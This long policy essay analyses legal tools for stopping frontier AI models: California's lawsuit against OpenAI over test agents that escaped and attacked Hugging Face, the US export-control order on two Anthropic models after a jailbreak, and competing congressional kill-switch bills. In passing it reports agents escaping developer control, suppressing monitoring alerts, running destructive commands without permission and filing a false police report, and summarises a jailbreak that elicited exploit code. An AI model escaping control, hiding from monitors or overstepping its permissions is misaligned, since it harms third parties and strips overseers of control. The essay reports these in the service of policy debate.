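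The nuisance claim concerns everybody, but the known attacks hit particular organisations. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, relays the state's fear that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions, but none of the incidents described in the suit did so. In its press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This addresses the problem because people bear that cost now, whether or not an agent ever attacks them. The argument is sensible, but if a court took it literally, many software companies would be a nuisance, since everyone who uses the internet pays for protection against insecure software.

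California's courts have extended nuisance law to dangerous products before. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. Knowledge was central to that case, which may be why the state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". Part of its evidence is that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This gives companies a reason to publish fewer warnings, since doing so would make them harder to sue on the same theory.

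### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". The company promised more isolated test environments and more money for stopping misbehaving agents quickly.

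The reply is right that other developers have had similar failures. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX alongside OpenAI. The fund drew it up with three other organisations and dated it four days before the state's suit. Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to vote-count data from the state of Georgia, both of which it attributes to Anthropic's models. But this is a weak legal defence, because a company that breaks the law remains liable even when its competitors break it too.

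The two sides also disagree about why the failure happened. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth first. According to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, he repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had disregarded red flags. On his account, the company could have met a reasonable standard and chose not to. OpenAI attributes the failure to misalignment, which it describes as a technical problem that nobody in the industry has solved.

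There is evidence for both. The state itself notes that OpenAI published research in November finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, and that in October the company reported that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts. These findings suggest that supervision is hard even for a developer that tries. But a developer does not have to solve misalignment to notice that hundreds of agents have been attacking another company for two and a half days. If OpenAI did have signs of earlier escapes and carried on, the lack of a better method does little to explain its conduct. The trial would have to establish what its staff knew and when.

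### Why California used general law

At his press conference, Bonta compared AI with cars and toys, and said that the law already forbids people to build or test things that can hurt others "without proper safeguards". The California Department of Justice had prepared this position well before the attack. In 2025, Bonta issued two legal advisories telling AI businesses and healthcare providers which existing laws they had to obey. The choice to rely on such laws still needs explaining, because SB 53 was in force in July and covers companies like OpenAI.

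Most of SB 53's duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The framework must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that they get around the company's oversight.

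This is close to the state's allegation that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. Under SB 53, a large developer commits a violation if it does not follow its published framework. Whether that provision applies depends on whether the policies OpenAI allegedly broke are in that framework, because SB 53 does not make policies binding if they are only in an internal manual.

The statute regulates the test environment much less closely. It sets no minimum standard for isolating agents or monitoring tests, and mainly requires developers to describe their own methods. A developer could publish a weak plan for containing its agents and follow it, and it would not break that part of the law even if the agents escaped. The Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law let a court judge whether the methods themselves were good enough.

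SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, but it defines these narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, and so far nobody has said that the Hugging Face attack hurt anyone. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents in the Hugging Face case escaped during a test of hacking. The state could argue that this test was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could reply that it was, or that the agents' behaviour did not show the required increase in risk. Either side might win that argument, but the state can avoid it by suing under general law.

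SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The Unfair Competition Law has no such exception.

SB 53 may still play a part in the case. The title of the state's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but a violation of SB 53 would also be an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state could therefore use a violation of SB 53 to obtain that law's remedies, including an injunction. SB 53's own enforcement section provides for a civil penalty and does not mention an injunction.

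An attorney general can also use general law in a state that has no AI safety statute. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June for releasing ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, and by November at least eight states had sued over harm to the chatbot's users, according to the Associated Press. General law may also still apply if a federal law overrides state rules written for AI, depending on the federal law's wording.

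The disadvantage is uncertainty about what the law requires. A developer can list the documents SB 53 requires it to publish, but it cannot tell from the words "unfair" or "nuisance" how much isolation a test of 1,000 agents needs. Until a court rules, a careful company has to guess, and it may be punished for a guess that looked reasonable at the time.

### What the fines amount to

The table compares the maximum penalties in the Unfair Competition Law, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier developers.

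| | Unfair Competition Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one |
| Who can sue for it | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| What counts as a violation | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements, or failure to follow the company's own framework | Failures to file required reports, and false statements |
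| Start date | Already in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

These fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies they apply to. In August 2026 The Business Times reported, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, that OpenAI was taking in revenue at a rate of over $40 billion a year. That is about $76,000 a minute, enough to cover SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million in about 13 minutes and New York's $3 million in about 39. Even if a court treated each of 80 incidents as a separate violation of SB 53 and imposed the maximum every time,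 the $80 million total would equal less than 18 hours of revenue.

The developer in the first section's example, which gains $50 million by skipping tests, would still be $49 million ahead after a single $1 million fine, even if the state were certain to catch it. If the chance of punishment were one in ten, the fine would deter only violations worth less than $100,000. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with $40 billion in revenue would be 1,200 times as large.

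The Unfair Competition Law initially appears even weaker. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents against both, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The court would need to find 400 violations to reach the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

But courts can count violations in other ways. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation, but had counted hundreds of thousands of marketing communications as separate violations. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and treated each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.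 Judges have discretion over the amount and would be unlikely to impose the maximum. Still, the fine under the general law could be either trivial or very large, and neither side can know which in advance.

### What an injunction adds

Besides penalties, the state asks for injunctions that would make OpenAI change its practices, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which means giving up profits made through the misconduct. Barmann reports that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties and equitable relief, which includes injunctions and disgorgement.

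An injunction governs what a company does next. A judge could forbid OpenAI from testing hacking agents until an outside expert had checked that the test environment was isolated, or require staff to watch such tests continuously and shut them down if an agent reached the internet. OpenAI could pay a $1 million fine, continue as before and pay again, but if it violated an injunction it would be in contempt of court.

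The main penalties for defying an injunction are non-financial. California law sets a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction issued under the Unfair Competition Law, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. OpenAI earns $6,000 in about five seconds. But a judge can also jail people who refuse to carry out an order they are able to obey. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a court appoint a receiver, who takes control of property or a business on the court's behalf, where this is necessary to prevent unfair competition. A court is unlikely to do that to OpenAI over a first order, but the possibility still makes a Californian injunction stronger than the EU's request to withdraw a model, which the Commission can enforce only with another fine.

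An injunction can also remove the incentive for a breach. Suppose a developer hopes to gain $50 million from a two-month head start, and a court bars it from using the results of its unsafe tests until it has repeated the tests properly. If repeating them takes two months, the developer loses the head start and the $50 million it hoped to gain, which is 50 times the maximum fine under SB 53. The state does not have to prove any amount of harm.

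Disgorgement adds little deterrence when breaches are rarely caught, although it looks like a simpler way of reaching the same result. If the developer has a one in ten chance of being caught and having to give up its $50 million, its expected gain is still $45 million. The state would have to add a fine of more than $450 million to make the breach unprofitable on average, compared with $500 million without disgorgement. The gain would also be hard to measure. OpenAI was testing experimental models, at least one of which it had not released, so it gained mostly time and knowledge, and a court would struggle to work out which of its later profits came from those tests.

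An injunction has to be specific enough for the company to follow and for the court to recognise a breach. That is difficult if the state does not know how the agents escaped in most of the 80 cases, so the dispute over the subpoenas affects the remedy as well as the proof. If a judge banned all testing of models without their usual safety filters, OpenAI could no longer find out how dangerous its models are when someone removes those filters, and safety laws exist partly to make developers find out. An order to isolate and monitor the tests would avoid this.

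There may currently be no reliable way to contain the most capable agents. If so, an injunction requiring effective containment would effectively ban testing them until someone found one. That may be the right outcome, but a judge who intends it should say so, because it would be a much larger decision than telling a company to fix its test environment.

Time also limits the lawsuit, because a trial could take years, during which OpenAI will train several more generations of models. The court can issue a preliminary injunction before then if the state shows that it is likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than acting. By late November no court had ruled on any part of the case.

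An order against OpenAI would also leave its competitors free to run the same kinds of tests. OpenAI alone would bear the cost and delay, and some of the dangerous testing might happen elsewhere. This is the most serious version of its complaint about being singled out. The suit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners would avoid this problem because it seeks an injunction against five developers. But unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice. A group that campaigns for AI safety may find that hard to prove.

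## The US export-control order on two Anthropic models

Five months before California sued OpenAI, seeking a court order that may take years, the US Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in one evening by sending the company a letter. The department relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

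### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

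The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model, and this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours, though its older models stayed available.

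Two weeks of intense talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because Commerce could vet a list of named organisations but not the general public.

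### How a letter stopped two models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, normally publishes lists of controlled items and rules for exporting them. It can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. HSF Kramer (2026) notes that BIS has increasingly used such letters, including to restrict Nvidia's exports to China.

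Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let BIS demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic could apply for licences through a government website, and the licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The 2018 Act allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to obey the same evening.

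The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. An engineering firm sharing blueprints can follow this rule because it knows who works for it.

Anthropic did not know the nationality of its users. People open accounts with an email address, and they can easily disguise their location, as the R Street Institute points out. Some customers had also built Fable 5 into their own software, so Anthropic would have needed to know their staff's nationality too. It said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to develop one. Shutting everyone out was the only sure way to comply. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's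 Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

Nationality was a poor test of danger. The order did not stop an American from querying the model and sending the answers abroad, but it barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using the model even to repair it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The Commerce Department exempted these researchers two weeks later.

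### Two accounts of the flaw

Commerce acted after a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and he accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

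Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic did not mention any earlier request to fix or withdraw the model, so it is unclear whether the company refused one.

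Anthropic tested its claim over the next two weeks. It reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

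If Anthropic's tests are right, the shutdown did not keep attackers from getting anything that Amazon had found. But the tests do not show what a more determined attacker could have obtained by the same method. Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept the public from using it as if it were Mythos 5, so officials had some reason to treat any weakness in them as serious. The export lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, summarizes the government's case as stopping the export first and deciding the technical merits later. That is reasonable for a few days, but it becomes harder to defend the longer officials have the evidence without publishing a finding.

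Anthropic also argued that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule against any bypass would halt almost every new frontier model. A government could accept that consequence, but it would then also have to stop comparable models from other companies. The Cato Institute raised this objection to the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to stop those models. The Pentagon was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, which made it look more like a punishment.

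### What Anthropic gave in return

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more of the harmless requests that ordinary users make during routine programming.

Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the letter.

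Anthropic's own list is more detailed. When a model advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will help them run tests. The company will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publishing them, set aside computing power for government testing and research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

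Anthropic has begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on one part of such a standard, a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scores each jailbreak by how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Commerce might have disagreed, but in June the two sides had no agreed scale for discussing it.

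The promises seem to have no legal force of their own, unlike the commitments that the European Commission can make binding under the AI Act, and are backed instead by the threat of another letter. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved users "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

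### Voluntary steps under pressure

On 2 June, ten days before the first letter, the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. It set up a voluntary mechanism for companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models. Federal agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing what models can do in cyberattacks, and Commerce stopped Fable 5 before that process existed.

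The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company called this a short-term step and said it should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

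No law seems to have required OpenAI to agree, but it did so two weeks after the same government had shut down a competitor's best models. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review process can be after that. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons for caution, so its agreement is weak evidence that a purely voluntary system works.

Limits on customers also do not reduce the risk from a developer's own tests. A list of approved customers could not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI itself was using the model.

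On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Unlike the June letter, the accord states its terms in advance and applies the same terms to every signatory. But it is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court.

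### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic's customers send questions to the model over the internet and get answers back, but the model's weights stay on servers the company controls. The Commerce Department therefore had to treat access to the model as an export, and several lawyers doubt that the law allows this.

Export controls on technology cover information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks weights are the part of a model that fits this definition most easily. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 would have explicitly controlled weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, since users never receive the weights. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce did not say which controlled items the two models were needed for.

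Access is harder to classify as an export. BIS told companies in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 BIS rule under which merely potential access to technology is not a "release".

Commerce could answer that a hosted model does leak technology, because a rival can train a copy on its answers to a huge number of questions. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of it. The Harvard essay replies that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release. The regulations do not treat sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source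 code.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, not particular answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which is what the two sides dispute.

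The military-intelligence ground has a different weakness. It concerns users in specified countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national. Semafor reported that officials feared some partners with access to Mythos were too closely linked to China. That concern does fit this part of the law, and it could justify requiring a licence for those partners, but hardly for a Canadian programmer.

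In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill does not settle the matter, because legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt. However, BIS itself had pressed for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

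By mid-November the bill had not become law, and BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires licences for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose the whole rule. Because the rule controls hardware, it does not settle whether a person who asks a model a question is receiving an export. On the arguments so far, Commerce has a good case for controlling model weights, a possible case for controlling some answers and a poor case for controlling all foreign use.

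### A stop power without a standard

The June order was more effective at stopping a model than anything the EU or California has tried. Commerce had Fable 5 offline three days after launch, while California took 15 weeks to get from a first letter to a lawsuit. In the first section's example, a developer gains $50 million from a two-month head start. If that gain accrued evenly, an 18-day stop would remove about $15 million of it, or 15 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

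A penalty also has to make clear what developers should avoid, and the order did this badly. Anthropic had broken no published standard. Before the launch, it had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private experts. Stigler's warning about zealous agencies applies, because cooperation protects a company less if it can still lose its model after cooperating in this way. Other developers could learn from the episode to respond fast when officials call, which is useful in an emergency, but not how strong their safeguards must be. Companies that find flaws in a partner's model may also hesitate to report them.

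If Sacks is right, the government made one request and then went straight to the top of the enforcement ladder, without an intermediate step such as an order to fix the flaw within a week. Commerce then eased its restrictions as Anthropic cooperated, much as Ayres and Braithwaite advise.

The procedure was also minimal. Anthropic received no written reasons and no formal hearing, and the public saw the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A Commerce spokesman defended the department's speed, pointing out that it had addressed its concerns in two weeks. European officials and other American allies were frustrated to find that they depended on decisions in Washington.

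No court reviewed the order while it was in force. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from most of the ordinary law on judicial review, though a plaintiff can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but a customer, Legion, an American legal-technology company with programmers in Canada, sued on 23 June. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. A government that can impose and lift an order within three weeks may never have to defend it in court.

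Commerce could fix part of this without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control stating the technical thresholds at which a model becomes a concern, so that every developer knows them in advance. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further. He wanted the government to have the power to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein argues that only Congress can supply the standards and procedure for such a power, and pending bills would create one.

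## Bills that would let the US government stop a model

By late 2026 Congress had four competing proposals to give the government legal power to stop a frontier model. Two are House bills with published texts, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three senators were negotiating another, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. The four differ on how much danger justifies a stop and on whether an official or a judge should order it. Unlike some other bills, none of the four would require a developer to get permission before building or releasing a model, as far as their terms are public.

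### The authors and their interests

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. House Democrats have since elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He wants the bill passed before the new Congress meets in January, which would give him an early success in that post. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists several groups that campaign for stricter AI rules among the bill's supporters.

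Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) the same day. Obernolte wants uniform national rules that do not slow American developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would also create a market for licensed private inspectors, called independent verification organisations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promoted this approach, welcomed the bill.

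Lieu and Obernolte had both signed a letter in June asking Commerce Secretary Lutnick what risk justified his order against Anthropic, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. They had seen how an agency might misuse the power to stop a model, but both of their bills leave the decision to use it to a cabinet secretary.

In the Senate, the negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports their terms, citing Reuters. Cruz's committee oversees the Commerce Department and its AI testers, so it would also oversee a law run by the department. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to test their models.

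Anthropic has the most direct interest, because the law would regulate it and the Commerce Department had already taken two of its models off the market. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* describes an earlier dispute, in which Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had also filed to go public, and investors dislike products that an official can halt by letter. Anthropic's draft would take that power away from officials. Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl, reports that the senators' deal was on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic, apparently over Commerce's powers to halt models. If so, the company has influenced two of the four proposals.

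### The terms compared

Only the two House bills have public texts. The terms given here for the Senate draft come from Stan and Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Politico obtained Anthropic's draft, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* gives a detailed account of it. The table's size thresholds for Anthropic's draft come from the policy framework the company published in June, as summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

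| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that offer others a system built with over $100 million of computing and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
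| What triggers a stop | An incident outside structured testing: loss of control, concealment, interference with a shutdown, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A present or impending risk of one incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | A model that the government judges unsafe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
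| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Commerce | The government, with a right to challenge it in federal court | A federal judge in Washington, if Commerce asks |
| Proof needed | A determination that an incident has occurred | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding | Still under negotiation | Enough to persuade the judge |
| How long it lasts | No time limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Not public | Not public |
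| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, $2 million a day for other violations | $10 million a day, and 10 years in prison for a wilful violation | Not public | Not public |

The Senate draft would also impose a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. Reuters reported that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those steps. A regulator could enforce this duty long before a disaster was imminent, but the senators would have to define "reasonable" or leave that to the courts.

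The daily penalties in the House bills are much larger than the fines in state law. The developer in the first section's example gains $50 million from a two-month head start, or less than $1 million a day, so even a penalty of $2 million a day would more than cancel the gain. The government can also easily see whether a public model is still online, so a developer that failed to take one down would almost certainly be punished.

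A fine is less likely to stop a model that earns a lot of money. OpenAI's revenue is over $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. If one model brought in $30 million of that daily revenue, the company could pay the Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million and still gain by leaving the model running. Under the FRONTIER Act, executives who did this could go to prison, and a court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation. The Kill Switch Act lets the Attorney General ask a court for "appropriate relief", which could include an injunction but does not guarantee one.

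Hidden use inside a company is harder to detect. The Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security verify a shutdown through audits, inspections or data from the system. The FRONTIER Act's orders would automatically extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade an order by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

### What the triggers would have missed in 2026

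The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were being tested on hacking, and the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment, so Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and one of the models in the attack was unreleased.

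On OpenAI's reading, the exclusion would cover most of the more than 80 times the company lost control of agents, since those also happened in testing. Some exclusion is reasonable, because a developer that provokes bad behaviour in a contained test should not face a shutdown for finding it. But the bill could protect such developers by excluding only tests that stay contained.

The revenue test creates another gap. The bill covers a company only if it earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, the law would not cover a new model until at least the year after its release, when it may already be obsolete. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, would not have been covered for the rest of that year. Homeland Security could fix this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days.

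The Kill Switch Act sets a very low threshold for incidents outside testing. A system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend counts as a loss of control, even if it causes no deaths or damage. Business Today mentions AI coding agents that ran destructive commands on companies' live data without permission. One such case could be enough for an order if the developer met the bill's size criteria. It would probably count as concealment if the agents that OpenAI reported in October suppressed monitoring alerts during ordinary work. The bill requires any order to be proportionate, but a hostile official could find a qualifying incident at almost any large developer.

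Anthropic's draft has the opposite problem. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has come close to widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. The draft might still have covered some of them, because its trigger is a future risk. Commerce could have argued in July that agents able to break into Hugging Face might break into a hospital next. But it would have had to persuade a judge that harm on that scale was imminent, when the one attack it could point to had injured nobody and was over before OpenAI announced it. Earlier escapes, such as the alleged access to Australian government data, would have made an even weaker case.

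The FRONTIER Act has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but it expressly covers development and internal use and does not exclude tests when the risk is catastrophic. Of the two published bills, only this one could clearly have stopped OpenAI's tests in July. Commerce could have acted at first on a preliminary determination, although it might have struggled to keep the tests stopped.

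The flaw that Amazon found in Fable 5 would probably not have justified a lasting stop under either House bill or Anthropic's draft. There had been no incident for the Kill Switch Act to cover, and Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor. But the FRONTIER Act would have weakened one of Anthropic's arguments, because it excludes risks from public information only if that information is available from a source other than another general-purpose model. Anthropic could still have relied on the vulnerabilities being already known, but not on OpenAI's models being able to find them.

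Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom has a stake in the inspection system, but its criticism is sound. The bill would let the government punish a developer that skips an inspection and stop a model when catastrophe is imminent, but a model that might cause 40 deaths falls below the threshold for an emergency order.

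### A dangerous model on a Friday evening

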